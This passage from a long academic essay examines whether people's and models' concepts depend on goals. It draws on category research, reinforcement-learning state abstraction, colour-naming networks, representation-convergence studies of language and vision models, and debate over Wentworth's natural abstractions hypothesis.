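Someone who has never seen a fire can still work out what to save, so how often people have encountered something can explain little about ad hoc categories such as "things to save from a fire". These categories leave ordinary ones, such as "dog", in place and even depend on them. We need to know that something is a dog to know that it is alive and may not find its own way out, and it remains a dog when the fire is over. Ad hoc categories clearly depend on people's goals, but they add to a shared classification without undermining it.

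Purposes can also affect which members of an ordinary category people consider good examples. Lynch and colleagues asked their 24 experts and 20 university students to rate how good an example of a tree each of the 48 species was. Only the familiarity of a tree's name reliably predicted the students' ratings. The experts rated tall trees as better examples and weedy trees as worse ones. With other factors held constant, their ratings correlated at 0.54 with height, −0.59 with weediness and only 0.09 with how often the tree occurred. The frequency measure was rough because it came from counts of street trees in two suburbs, which did not include white oak, the experts' best example.

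Weediness clearly reflects what people want from trees. It is less certain that height does, since the experts rarely mentioned shade as a concern and height may matter simply because it distinguishes trees from shrubs. Ratings differed only modestly between experts with different jobs. Taxonomists had formed no weed groups when sorting, but they too rated weedy trees as poor examples, and the average ratings of any two expert groups correlated between 0.75 and 0.81.

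None of this shows where "tree" ends. The lowest rating could mean either a very poor example of a tree or something that was not a tree, so the ratings can't separate a change in the best example from a change in the boundary. Best examples can also shift easily. Solomon and colleagues mention a study by Barsalou and Sewell in which students at Emory University judged birds from the point of view of someone in China. Their judgements of which birds were typical changed dramatically, although they had no new experience of birds.

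### Foods by kind and by occasion

Ad hoc categories may last only as long as the goal, but other categories that cut across biological kinds are part of everyday life. In *Food for thought*, Ross and Murphy (1999) ran seven studies in which people listed, rated and sorted categories of food. People grouped foods both by kind, such as fruit, vegetables and meat, and by situation, such as snacks and breakfast foods. A bagel is both a bread and a breakfast food, but eggs are a breakfast food that isn't bread, and most people would not count every bread as a breakfast food.

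According to Solomon and colleagues, both sets of categories seem well established in memory, and people use them to answer different questions. Participants used kinds to infer properties of the food itself, such as whether it gives people energy, and situations to infer when people eat it or whether it costs less. This resembles the landscapers' two ways of grouping trees, but most people have both classifications of food without special training.

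The ability develops early. Nguyen and Murphy (2003), in *An Apple is More Than Just a Fruit*, found that children aged four and seven could place a single food in both a kind and an occasion category. They also found that even three-year-olds used both types, but only the older children used evaluative categories such as junk food.

The occasion categories depend less clearly on the learner's own goals. An observer who never ate could notice that cereal, eggs and bagels appear together in the morning, and so have a reason to form the category "breakfast food". People's purposes created the pattern, but once it exists, anyone who wants to predict what will be on the table can find it. A record of what people eat and when would not be enough to define "healthy food", however. Cross-classification shows that one set of objects can support several useful groupings. If all of those groupings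 were already in the data, this result fits salience filtering as well as it fits goal-relativity.

Murphy and Ross (1999), in *Induction with cross-classified categories*, tested whether people who have two classifications use both together. In six experiments with foods, they found some evidence that people can draw on more than one category for an inference. But research on social stereotypes suggests that one category may suppress another. After people saw an Asian woman eating noodles, stereotypes about Asians became more active and stereotypes about women became less active. Watching her put on make-up had the opposite effect.

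Solomon and colleagues say that this finding needs replication. They also point out that if people add new information only to the category they are using at the time, they could build up a different record of the same events for each category. A purpose would then filter the evidence available for later learning as well as select a grouping for the task at hand.

### Goals and scientific theories

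De Benedetto (2024), in *Theoretical concepts as goal-derived concepts*, argues that purposes shape several scientific concepts, as they do snacks and weed trees. He holds that force, gene and hardness are more like "clothes for the winter" than like "dog", because scientists construct and use them to meet particular goals. Philosophers traditionally assumed instead that concepts such as force and gene have stable meanings throughout a theory, that common properties determine what falls under them, and that their main role is to represent things in the world.

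Danks (2015), in *Goal-dependence in (scientific) ontology*, draws a stronger conclusion about which things science gives us reason to believe in. Two theories of the same subject could each be the best for some reasonable scientific goal, yet their ontologies (the sets of things they treat as existing) could be incompatible. We cannot directly inspect the world to see which higher-level objects it contains, so we rely on our best theories, and which theory is best depends partly on what we want it to do. Danks stresses that this possibility does not depend on any special claim about human minds, values or societies.

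His first case uses constructed causal systems, studied through simulation and theoretical analysis. Suppose that a scientist has a set of raw measurements, R, and wants to predict a target, T. The scientist can combine the raw measurements into new variables, C. These variables might be averages or totals, and their usefulness depends on the kind of prediction. Someone who only observes C needs

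P(T | C = c),

the probability of each outcome given that C has the value c. Someone who plans to change C needs

P(T | do(C = c)),

the probability of each outcome if an intervention *sets* C to c. The variables that are best for one goal need not be best for the other. The analysis, by Stephen Fancsali, tried several versions of the second goal, including predicting the level of T after an intervention and predicting how much it would change. The incompatible ontologies did not depend on which version he used.

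People with different goals may need to sort the same plants differently. Suppose half the plants in a garden are watered regularly. Of these, 70 per cent are healthy, compared with 30 per cent of the rest, and the difference is entirely due to the water. Ninety per cent of healthy plants have green leaves, as do 10 per cent of unhealthy ones. An inspector who wants to identify the healthy plants, and can record only leaf colour or watering, should record leaf colour. Sorting by leaf colour is right 90 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for watering. A gardener who wants healthier plants should sort them by watering, because watering a dry plant raises its chance of health from 30 to 70 per cent, while painting its leaves green would not make it healthier.

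The divisions cross, since some watered plants have yellow leaves and some dry ones have green leaves. Extra capacity would not necessarily make the divisions match. If the inspector also recorded watering, the best guess about each plant's health would still follow its leaf colour, so accuracy would stay at 90 per cent. Recording watering would help only if the inspector wanted exact probabilities rather than just a verdict.

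Danks's second case comes from research on how to divide the ocean into regions. Climate scientists summarise a region's state in an index, such as its average surface temperature, and relate it to weather elsewhere. They must first decide which stretch of water counts as one region, and Danks argues that different scientific goals lead to incompatible answers. Nobody can yet intervene directly on an ocean index, as Danks notes, so anyone who wants regions that suit causal questions has to infer the causes from observations. Philosophers disagree about when such inferences are legitimate.

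Suppose two neighbouring stretches of water nearly always warm and cool together, but only the northern one affects rainfall inland. A forecaster can treat them as a single region and lose almost no accuracy. But someone who wants to know what would happen if only the southern stretch warmed needs to keep them separate.

### Whether the rival divisions contradict each other

The forecaster's single region is the other scientist's two regions joined together, so the maps differ only in how finely they divide things. The garden is a harder case because neither division subdivides the other, but both are coarser versions of the same division into four groups: watered plants with green leaves, watered plants with yellow leaves, dry plants with green leaves, and dry plants with yellow leaves. Merging these groups in pairs gives the inspector's categories, and pairing them differently gives the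 gardener's.

The same is true of any two divisions of the same items. If we lay one map of ocean regions over another, the overlaps form a finer map, from which we can recover both originals. A patch of water can belong to one region for forecasting and another for causal analysis, just as a town can be in both a county and a river basin. The maps contradict each other only if each mapmaker also claims that their own regions are real and the other's are not.

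This seems to leave Danks with a disagreement about usefulness. His framework allows the raw measurements as one possible set of variables. With unlimited data, these would predict at least as well as any summary, since anyone who has the measurements can calculate the summary. A summary can do better only when detail has a drawback. For example, ten stretches of water that can each be warm or cold have 1,024 possible combinations, and a hundred years of annual records would leave at least 924 of them unobserved. Any learner, human or not, would face this shortage, which supports Danks's claim that the need for different theories does not come from human limitations alone.

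A pluralist, who accepts more than one ontology, can reply that the overlaps on a finer map aren't shown to be the ocean's real parts just because we can draw them. If we believe in higher-level objects because our best theories use them, we have less reason to believe in a patchwork that no successful theory uses than in either set of regions. To prefer the patchwork, we would have to assume that the finest description is the true one. Danks concedes that his argument will probably not persuade someone who already thinks that every higher-level object is nothing more than the sum of its parts.

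Another way to avoid pluralism is to combine all the goals into a single score and accept whichever theory scores highest. Danks allows that this might work, but he knows of no concrete proposal and expects the right weights to vary between contexts and subjects. In that case, the choice of weights would again depend on the goals. The philosopher Philip Kitcher makes a similar argument about goals but leaves open whether one ontology could be best for all of them.

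The pluralist's reply matters less for human concepts than for metaphysics. The gardener and the inspector can have good reasons to form different concepts whether or not either has found the plants' "real" kinds, and that is enough to make the concepts they use relative to their goals. But their concepts can be translated into each other only if someone has kept both measurements. An inspector who inherits a notebook that records only leaf colour can estimate which plants had water but will often be wrong, because watered and dry plants with green leaves fall into the same category.

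## Changing a model's objective while its data stay the same

People who differ in purpose nearly always differ in experience too, as the taxonomists and the park workers did. With computer models, researchers can vary the two separately. They can train a model twice on the same records and change only its objective, the quantity that training rewards, or they can keep the objective and change the records.

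### Which states an agent can merge

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The usual mathematical setting is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, a reward r(s, a), and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. A *state abstraction* merges states so that the agent treats them as one. Each merged group works like a concept, and the theory gives exact conditions for which states may belong to it.

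*Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) groups earlier proposals into five kinds of abstraction. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* (Walsh, Li and Littman) summarises what each kind preserves and whether an agent that plans with the merged states will still find the best policy (rule for choosing actions).

| What merged states must share | Does planning still find the best policy? |
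|---|---|
| Rewards and transitions for every action | Yes |
| The value of every action under every policy | Yes |
| The value of every action under the best policy | Yes |
| The best action and its value | Yes |
| The best action only | Not always |

The conditions get weaker down the table, so an agent can merge more and more states. If states need to share only their best action, the agent merges too many. Two states may have the same best action even though one leads to far more reward, and an agent that has merged them can't tell which one to aim for.

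The strictest kind is known as *bisimulation*. As *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) defines it, states s and s′ may merge only if, for every action a and every merged group C,

r(s, a) = r(s′, a) and Σ_{u∈C} P(u | s, a) = Σ_{u∈C} P(u | s′, a).

A bisimulation groups two states together only if each action brings the same immediate reward from both and the same chance of reaching each group. In an example from *Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments* (2019), a bisimulation groups views of a room by where the dishes are and how dirty they are, regardless of the wallpaper.

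Even this strict condition depends on reward. Suppose a room has a lamp and a window, and an agent can flick the lamp's switch or move the window. Both actions always work. One agent earns a point for every step that starts with the lamp on, and another for every step that starts with the window open.

| State | Reward for light | Reward for air |
|---|---|---|
| Lamp on, window open | 1 | 1 |
| Lamp on, window shut | 1 | 0 |
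| Lamp off, window open | 0 | 1 |
| Lamp off, window shut | 0 | 0 |

The agent rewarded for light can merge the two states with the lamp on, and also the two with the lamp off, because the window affects neither its reward nor what the switch does. The agent rewarded for air can ignore the lamp in the same way. Each agent merges states that the other keeps apart, although both may have learned from an identical log of every state, action and outcome. An agent without any reward could merge all four states, since it would have no reward for their differences to affect. An agent must keep all four apart to preserve all the dynamics, whatever the reward turns out to be.

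This is a pure case of goal-relativity. The conditions don't depend on frequency, so a filter that made open windows rare in the log would not move either boundary as long as some remained. Extra capacity would not make the agents' boundaries match either, because neither agent would do better by tracking the feature it ignores.

Giving agents several goals can bring them back into agreement. An agent that earns one point for light and two for air has four different rewards to predict, so it needs all four states. Walsh and colleagues' algorithm for transferring abstractions to new tasks uses a similar rule, keeping any feature that mattered in at least one earlier task. Two agents with different histories could therefore end up with the same features, provided that each agent's tasks, taken together, depended on the same ones.

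### Naming colours that are harder to tell apart

Exact theory assumes a learner that makes no mistakes. In *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021) tested real neural networks on the 330 colour chips of the World Color Survey. A speaker network saw a target chip and sent one of 1,024 possible words to a listener network, which had to choose the target from two chips. The networks started with no colour words, and training rewarded only success in the game.

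The researchers varied the smallest perceptual distance allowed between the target and the other chip. All chips were equally likely to be the target throughout, so the speaker's source distribution stayed the same. The distortion function changed, because confusing two similar colours does no harm in a game where they never appear together. The separation of data and goals isn't quite perfect, since the listener saw closer pairs in some games than in others.

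Closer distractors led to more complex vocabularies. Complexity ranged from 0.84 to 2.8 bits across 60 successful games, and the overall trend was significant (P = 0.004), although no two difficulty levels differed significantly. Bits only roughly indicate the number of terms, because seven equally common terms with sharp boundaries carry about 2.8 bits, but a larger vocabulary with overlapping terms could carry the same amount.

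Chaabouni and colleagues found that the placement of colour terms differed partly from that in human languages but also had important similarities. In particular, the colours under one term tended to form a convex region, meaning one without dents or holes. The comparison with human languages does not show whether harder games moved boundaries or only added new ones. There is little reason to expect much movement, because the minimum distance applied to the whole colour space and so raised the need for precision everywhere. A more direct test of goal-relativity would, for example, penalise mistakes about lightness more than mistakes about hue, and then reverse the penalties.

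The networks also used simpler vocabularies than the game rewarded. The researchers built vocabularies by clustering, and with the closest distractors, the simplest of these that guaranteed success needed 5.39 bits. The best networks used 2.50 bits and succeeded about 95 per cent of the time. The limit seems to come from having to send separate words, since vocabularies became more complex when training allowed more continuous messages. Larger speaker networks settled on simpler vocabularies, so adding parameters doesn't reliably add categories. Testing whether differences disappear when capacity rises therefore requires changing the limit on categories directly.

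Zhang, Ürker and colleagues (2026) changed both the objective and the data in *Modeling Human-Like Color Naming Behavior in Context*. Their networks first learned English colour words from about 12,400 human descriptions, with training that rewarded agreement with the human label. Some networks then played a game in which the speaker named a colour shown with two other colours, and training rewarded the listener's success. Separately, the researchers duplicated examples of rare words in the first-stage data until each word appeared at least 100 or 200 times.

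| Training | Terms used | Convexity | Distance from human prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 13.6 | 0.60 | 10.3 |
| Human labels, rare words raised to 200 | 35.9 | 0.42 | 12.2 |
| Human labels, then a game with one listener | 31.8 | 0.24 | 39.7 |
| Rare words raised to 200, then a game with one listener | 42.6 | 0.20 | 27.1 |
| Human labels, then games with 30 listeners | 21.7 | 0.31 | 49.2 |
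| English speakers | 49.0 | 0.32 | – |

Changing the frequencies and adding the game each more than doubled the number of terms. The new frequencies hardly moved the prototypes, but the game left them almost four times as far from the human ones as before. This is some of the clearest evidence that an objective can change where categories are placed as well as how fine they are.

This does not show that the objective *determined* the new placement. The game rewards any vocabulary that speaker and listener share, so nothing in it keeps the networks close to English usage. Many sets of boundaries might have worked equally well. Games with 30 listeners brought convexity close to the human figure, presumably because conventions shared with only one partner no longer worked, but the prototypes ended up even further from the human ones. Earlier exposure also limited the effect of the new objective,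 since networks that had seen more of the rare words drifted less.

The data also changed somewhat, because the game added 30 rounds of training on newly generated colours. The researchers matched these colours to the human data only for how close the distractors were. Some of the drift may come from the extra training or the new colours.

### Categories inside language models

A language model's objective is to predict words. People use categories for many other purposes, so comparing the two might show what prediction alone produces. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 40 language models with human judgements from three classic psychology studies, which covered 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as furniture and birds.

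The researchers extracted each model's *embedding* of every item, the list of numbers that the model uses to represent a word. They used k-means to sort the embeddings into as many groups as there were human categories. They measured how well the groups agreed with the human categories using a score that is 0 at chance and 1 for identical groupings. Averaged over the models, the score was about 0.45 for embeddings of isolated words and about 0.55 in each model's best layer. BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60, which matched or beat models a hundred times its size.

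The models did worse on typicality. People consider a robin a better example of a bird than a penguin is, so a model with human-like categories might place "robin" nearer to "bird" than "penguin". The correlation between this closeness and people's ratings was below 0.2 for most models and 0.38 for BERT.

These results fit what we know about people. "Bird" and "furniture" are far apart on nearly any measure, so models trained on different objectives should all separate them easily. Ratings of good examples depend more on purpose, as the tree experts showed with weedy trees. But closeness to a category's name is also a crude test of typicality. Besides a word's meaning, its embedding has to reflect its grammar and the words it usually appears with, and "robin" and "bird" may differ in both.

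Shani and colleagues also scored categories on compression, using the sum

L = I(X; C) + β × average squared distance from the category's centre,

where I(X; C) is the mutual information between item and category, and β is a weight. Lower scores are better. The models' clusters scored lower than the human categories at every number of clusters tried. The researchers conclude that models aim for statistical compression and people for flexibility.

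That conclusion is too strong for the evidence. K-means directly minimises the second term of the score, which gave the clusters an advantage in the comparison. The distances are also between embeddings, so a human category may look loose in this space and still be compact by the measures that matter to the people who use it. The researchers also found no correlation between a model's score and its performance on a general knowledge test.

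The most useful contrast for our question is between *encoder* and *decoder* models. Encoders, such as BERT, learn to fill in missing words using the text on both sides. Decoders, which include most recent chatbots, learn to predict the next word from the text before it. Encoders generally matched human typicality better despite being smaller, and Shani and colleagues attribute this to the models' training objectives. This is plausible, but the two groups of models also differ in size, age and training data. The researchers had to leave out closed commercial models because they could not inspect their embeddings.

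### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

If objectives shape categories, models with different objectives should represent the world differently. In a much-discussed paper, *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) reported that vision models and language models measure the distance between items in increasingly similar ways as the models grow. They proposed that models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, which they compared to Plato's idea of an ideal reality behind appearances. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), much of the earlier research on such similarity had covered only computer vision. Agreement with language models seemed more impressive because a model trained only on text has never processed an image.

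*Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) tested how much the finding depends on the items used for comparison. Two models may look alike on one set of images and much less alike on another. The training objective was a crucial factor in whether similarities stayed consistent across datasets, which counts against a version of the hypothesis in which objectives don't matter.

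The most detailed retest, *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026), found two ways in which larger models can look more alike by chance. First, if a network describes each item by d numbers and a comparison uses n items, some common measures give unrelated networks a score that grows with d/n, and larger models usually have a larger d. Second, researchers tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match. Deeper models have more pairs of layers to compare, so a high best match is more likely to occur by chance.

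To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairing between images and texts, which destroys any real relationship, and recalculated the scores many times. They took the value τ that only about 5 per cent of the shuffled scores exceeded, and converted a real score s with a maximum of 1 to

(s − τ) / (1 − τ),

or to zero if s was below τ. A raw score of 0.6 would become 0.2 if τ were 0.5, for instance.

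They repeated the original test with 1,024 image-text pairs and 204 pairings of a vision model with a language model. The table gives the correlation between a language model's capability and its similarity to vision models.

| Measure | What it compares | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | The whole pattern of similarities among items | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | The overall shape of the representation | 0.89 | 0.39 |
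| Mutual nearest neighbours | Which ten items lie closest to each item | About 0.85 | About 0.85 |

After correction, the global measures no longer clearly increased with scale. The overlap between models' nearest neighbours still did, and chance can explain little of that overlap, since two unrelated models would share only about 1 per cent of their neighbours. The distances to those neighbours did not match across models. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, in which models converge on which items are near which others. They found the same pattern when they compared video models with language models.

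Researchers have not agreed on what to conclude. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) describes four studies that apply different criteria to the same models and reach conflicting conclusions. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out that the local and global measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so the contrast between them is hard to interpret.

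For concepts, the difference between neighbours and distances matters a great deal. Take 1,000 patches of ground spaced evenly from 0 to 1 by firmness. Suppose a second learner places each patch at the square of its firmness, which squeezes the soft patches together and spreads out the firm ones. About 97 per cent of the patches keep exactly the same ten nearest neighbours. But if each learner forms the best two categories by squared distance, the boundary for the second learner, measured on the original scale, satisfies

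4b² − b − 1 = 0, so b ≈ 0.64,

instead of 0.5. The learners agree almost perfectly about neighbours and disagree about one patch in seven. Convergence on neighbours is therefore compatible with a good deal of goal-relativity, at least for things that shade into one another. Where wide gaps separate the clusters, shared neighbours would probably be enough for shared categories.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes a related philosophical objection. Similarity scores based on covariance can't resolve the "disjunction problem", the question of whether something represents, say, snow or "snow or loose sand". If an internal state responds to both, we can't tell from its correlation with snow which of the two concepts the model has. The paper suggests that a stronger version of the hypothesis may require examining how models use their representations in tasks.

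### A filter that all the models share

The models in these comparisons also all learned from data that people made. People decided what to photograph, what to write and which pictures to put next to which text. A vision model and a language model may therefore agree because both learned from the same selection of the world. Some of the vision models that Gröger and colleagues used are CLIP models, which learn by matching pictures to captions, so their training directly favors agreement with text.

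*Reality and Practice* makes the point through the mathematics of the original paper, in which Huh and colleagues analysed models that learn which observations belong together. It argues that those models converge on a statistic of how often things occur together in the distribution that generates the data. This need not be a fact about reality in any deeper sense.

The two coins from earlier show how such a statistic can mislead. In the record that omits every case of two tails, "heads then tails" makes up 1/3 of the cases, whereas independence would predict only 2/3 × 1/3, or 2/9. The pair is 1.5 times as common as it should be, an association of

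log₂ 1.5 ≈ 0.58 bits.

Any number of models could learn this association and agree on it perfectly, even though it exists only in the record. Larger models would agree more closely because they would estimate it more accurately.

If people merely photograph some kinds of thing more often than others, models can still converge on variables that really exist. But we can't tell from their agreement which kind of filter was at work, because all the models learned from data that had already been filtered.

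The test items add a second filter. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that the models alone are unlikely to explain how well representations align, because a representation depends on both the model and its inputs. If researchers compare models only on photographs with clear subjects, they won't learn whether the models represent blurred backgrounds similarly.

One way to reduce the problem is to use an environment instead of a corpus, so that no caption writer decides what to mention. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) studies models that learn to predict what happens next in a particular environment. It predicts that any capable model of that environment should arrive at the same representation. In one test, the researchers joined parts of different models using a simple mapping between their representations. For several pairs of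 good models, the combination could still plan successfully, though the models' architecture limited how well this worked. But all the models had the same kind of objective, predicting the environment, so the result is better evidence about shared data than about different goals.

Satellite images, molecular measurements and continuous sensor readings would also avoid captions. Human interests still shape these data, because people choose the instrument, its resolution and where to point it. But those choices mostly affect what gets recorded, so the data keep some salience filtering without including a writer's way of sorting things. The most informative experiment would train models on one such record with objectives that reward different distinctions. One model of a coastline might predict erosion and another shipping. If both learned the same boundaries without human labels in their training,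 a shared human filter would be a much less likely explanation for the match.

### Recoverable and prominent distinctions

Two models can contain the same information and still group things differently. Suppose one network uses two numbers to describe the room with the lamp and window. The lamp's number is 0 or 10, and the window's is 0 or 1. Another network uses 0 or 1 for the lamp and 0 or 10 for the window. Either description gives the state of both lamp and window without error, and rescaling converts one into the other.

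Yet the networks score low on linear CKA, a measure of similarity on which 1 is a perfect match. If the four states are equally common, the networks' score is 200/10,001, or about 0.02. K-means with two clusters would divide the states by the lamp in one network and by the window in the other.

Both distinctions can be recovered from either network, but each network makes a different one prominent. Training can determine which distinctions are recoverable without determining which are prominent. *From Plato to Aristotle* cites a result that models trained to predict through a final linear step learn representations that are identifiable up to an invertible linear map. Such a map can stretch one feature and shrink another without losing either.

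Distinguishing whether information is recoverable from how prominent it is explains some of the conflict in the evidence. Joining two world models with a simple mapping tests whether one model's information is recoverable in a form the other can use, while CKA and k-means are sensitive to prominence. Different distinctions can also be prominent at different stages of processing in the same model. Shani and colleagues found that the layers that best separated human categories did worse on typicality than the input embeddings.

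An objective can also remove a distinction. According to *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (2026), a representation based on the coarsest bisimulation keeps exactly what an agent needs to predict rewards and make decisions. This helps a robot that has to ignore moving backgrounds. But if the agent rewarded for light keeps only the lamp's state, rescaling its representation can't recover the window's state. A model trained to predict every kind of sentence people write benefits from keeping far more, including distinctions that are useful only to landscapers or only to botanists. Changing its objective is therefore more likely to affect how prominent those distinctions are than whether the model can represent them.

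## Whether goals choose from a fixed set of concepts

A general language model may hold both the landscapers' and the botanists' groupings of trees and give one more prominence. John Wentworth believes minds in general work similarly. In his view, each environment has a limited set of natural abstractions, and a mind's goals and senses determine which ones it uses. Goals would then strongly affect which concepts a mind has but hardly affect where their boundaries fall.

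### A list with gaps between its entries

Wentworth describes the list as roughly *discrete*. Erik and colleagues explain this with their rotating gear. Instead of the gear's rotational speed ω or its temperature T, a system could in principle track only the mixture

aω + bT

for some pair of numbers a and b. Varying a and b smoothly gives an endless family of quantities, each barely different from the next. If discreteness is true, most minds that deal with gears use ω or T or both, and hardly any use a mixture. Slightly different versions of a concept may suit minds with different values or surroundings, but the differences must be too small for one natural abstraction to shade into another.

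Such a list would change how we interpret the three effects of interest described at the start. A missing concept would be an entry that someone has had no occasion to use. Finer granularity would mean using extra entries within a broader one. When two peoples' boundaries cross, each would be using a different entry, as with "fish" and "mammal". The walkers with heavy loads and the neighbours who store food in the ground would not disagree about the ground, because firmness and temperature would both be on the list. Giving more weight to one property counted as goal-relativity earlier, since it changes which concept people use. If the list is fixed, it changes only which available concept they have practice with, which is much closer to salience filtering. A discrete list does rule out a boundary that slides a little with every small change in what people want.

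The mathematics of natural latents does not yet supply this discreteness. Any patch of the gear reveals both ω and T, and therefore every mixture of them, so the redundancy condition doesn't distinguish the mixtures from the originals. The pair (ω, T) carries the same information as the pair (ω + T, ω − T), so the theorem that lets two agents translate their natural latents fixes the information they share but not how they split it into concepts. Wentworth acknowledges this gap in *The Plan* (2025), a yearly account of his research, where he writes that the theory covers what information has to be passed around much better than how to represent it.

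He also describes a partial remedy, which is looking for components of the summary that are natural over different pieces of the system. Two meshing gears of equal size turn at the same speed but can differ in temperature. A gear and the housing around it can share a temperature, but only the gear turns. Speed and temperature can be separated because the gear shares its speed with the other gear and its temperature with the housing, but doesn't share the mixture of the two with either.

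### How few examples a word takes

Wentworth treats the way people learn words as evidence for a short list of possible concepts. In the comments on his 2021 essay, he points out that one person can work out what another means by a word without an astronomical number of examples. He argues that this is possible only if there are far fewer potential meanings than ways the world could be.

There are 2¹⁰⁰ ways to divide 100 objects into those that a word covers and those that it doesn't. A yes-or-no example can at best halve the number of candidates, so a learner who considered all of them possible would need to hear about all 100 objects. A learner who knew that the word stood for one of a million natural concepts could manage with 20 well-chosen examples. People often manage with fewer, so both speakers must start from much the same small set of likely meanings.

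This is a good argument that the set of likely meanings is small, but a small set need not be discrete. Suppose a word's boundary could fall anywhere on a line from 0 to 1. The possible boundaries form a continuum, yet seven well-chosen examples locate the right one to within 1 per cent. People rarely need more precision than that in conversation, so two people could have slightly different concepts all their lives and never notice.

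The argument also doesn't show that the set of concepts comes from the world. People might find the same meanings likely because they have similar brains, upbringings or purposes. Erik and colleagues take quick learning as evidence of natural abstractions among humans, but they accept that similarities between human minds are only weak evidence about minds in general.

Wentworth denies that two people can have intuitive notions of snow that are extremely close but different. He allows that their definitions may differ slightly, because he thinks the brain does not store meanings as definitions. People were already referring to trees before microscopes showed them that wood is made of cells. Their description was incomplete, but the discovery did not make them decide that most of the things they had called trees were really "cell-trees". Asking people for definitions is therefore a poor test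 of whether concepts are discrete, and watching how they sort difficult cases is a better one.

The difficult cases are less favourable to him. *Convergence of abstractions*, a web page about research on how abstractions work, says that people share many concepts, such as "cat" and "pain", but disagree about whether a particular colour is blue or green and about how "freedom" applies to a particular situation. It raises the question of when such disagreements are errors and when they come from different goals. If the list is discrete, people who disagree about a blue-green cup should be able to discover that one of them has misjudged the colour, or that they had different entries in mind. But if both see the cup clearly and mean "blue" in its ordinary sense, it is hard to see what either discovery would be.

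### One particle in a gas

*Natural abstractions are observer-dependent* (2024) records a conversation in which Martín Soto challenged Wentworth on his standard example of a system with natural abstractions, a gas. Soto suggested that pressure is a useful abstraction because people care about large-scale patterns, and that it would not be useful to someone who cared about the exact position of one particle.

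He made the point with *microstates*, which are full specifications of where every particle is and how it is moving. Measuring pressure groups together all the microstates that have the same pressure. Someone who cares about one particle would rather group microstates by where that particle is, which would split up microstates that have the same pressure. Because all the particles in the gas are alike, knowing the pressure gives practically no information about the position of this one.

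Wentworth replied that observers can't choose just any grouping, because they can use only the distinctions their observations allow, and those observations have limited precision. The motion of a gas is chaotic, so each collision multiplies any error. If every collision made an error ten times larger, an observer who knew a particle's position to one part in a trillion would lose track of it after 12 collisions. Measuring a thousand times more precisely would let the observer track it for only three more. Molecules in air collide billions of times a second, so after any noticeable delay the observer can do no better than a forecast based on pressure, volume and temperature. Someone who cares about a finer detail, such as the tenth binary digit of the position, can't predict it at all, so no abstraction would help them.

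Someone who cares about the particle would use the volume, which gives the space it must be in, and the temperature, which gives its likely speeds. Once these are known, pressure adds nothing about this particle. Soto is therefore right that pressure is useless to this person, and Wentworth is right that they have no better summary available. Even with an unusual goal, this person uses two of the three existing variables and no new one, as we would expect if people choose concepts from a fixed list according to their goals.

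Both of them conceded points. Soto restated the position as saying that an observer's senses fix a set of distinctions and a natural abstraction is a summary of that set, so observers with different senses may have different natural abstractions. He added that if we defined abstractions as summaries of what an observer needs to know about one chosen variable, they might depend on goals too. Wentworth replied, "Yup, that all sounds right." Soto accepted that an agent who cares about something its senses can't reveal is stuck, and that evolved creatures will tend to have goals whose progress they can observe. He concluded that the important question is how much convergence there is in practice, and guessed that dependence on the observer would not obstruct Wentworth's research.

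Wentworth had already used the goal-dependent definition in an earlier essay. *What is Abstraction?* begins with a detailed model of a system and a set of "queries", the things that someone wants to predict. The abstract model keeps exactly the information relevant to those queries. Different queries can give different abstractions, so goals affect the result from the first step. His later work replaces the chosen queries with whatever is relevant far away. This removes the explicit choice, but the result suits every mind only if what each mind cares about is far away in that sense.

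Wentworth's 2025 account of the gas makes no such allowance for the observer. He writes in *The Plan* that energy, particle count and volume summarise everything that anyone, whether human, alien or superintelligence, can use to predict the gas's motion after a relatively short time. This is consistent with what he conceded to Soto, because every real observer starts with some uncertainty, and the gas soon magnifies it so much that better senses make little difference.

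Many other systems erase much less information. An impurity in a crystal can stay in the same place for years, and a printed page keeps every letter. Someone who cares about one letter can follow it as easily as someone else can follow the plot. A commenter on Soto's post made a similar objection, calling the gas misleading because it has one useful summary and no useful levels in between. A realistic situation may have a huge number of equally valid natural abstractions at many levels of detail, and a limited mind will learn only a tiny share of them. Even if these abstractions form a discrete list, the list may be so long that goals mostly determine which concepts a mind has.

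### The pixel game

Later in 2024, Alfred Harwood argued against the hypothesis in *Abstractions are not Natural*. He claimed that whenever two systems converge on the same abstractions, they do so almost entirely because the systems are similar. He then designed a game in which two agents differ only in their goals.

The board is a 6-by-6 square of pixels, each black or white at random. An agent sees the whole board, moves a cursor one pixel at a time, and can flip the colour of the pixel under it. After a million steps, the agent receives a score and the game restarts with a new random board. Agent A earns a point for each black pixel in the top half and each white pixel in the bottom half. Agent B earns a point for each black pixel in the inner 4-by-4 square and each white pixel on the rim around it.

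With plenty of memory, either agent could store a separate instruction for every pixel. If training penalises long programs, the agent does better by grouping pixels that need the same treatment. A's short program needs "top half" and "bottom half", and B's needs "inner square" and "rim". Harwood did not train the agents and says only that he suspects this would happen, though it is hard to see how a short program could do well with the other agent's groups.

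| | Inner square | Rim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top half | 8 | 10 | 18 |
| Bottom half | 8 | 10 | 18 |
| Total | 16 | 20 | 36 |

The two divisions are statistically independent. The inner square contains 8 of the 18 pixels in the top half and 16 of the 36 pixels overall, which is 4/9 in both cases. Knowing that a pixel is in the top half therefore doesn't help predict whether it is in the inner square, and the mutual information between the divisions is zero. The goals are unrelated too. A board that is perfect for A scores 18 out of 36 for B, the same as a random board scores on average.

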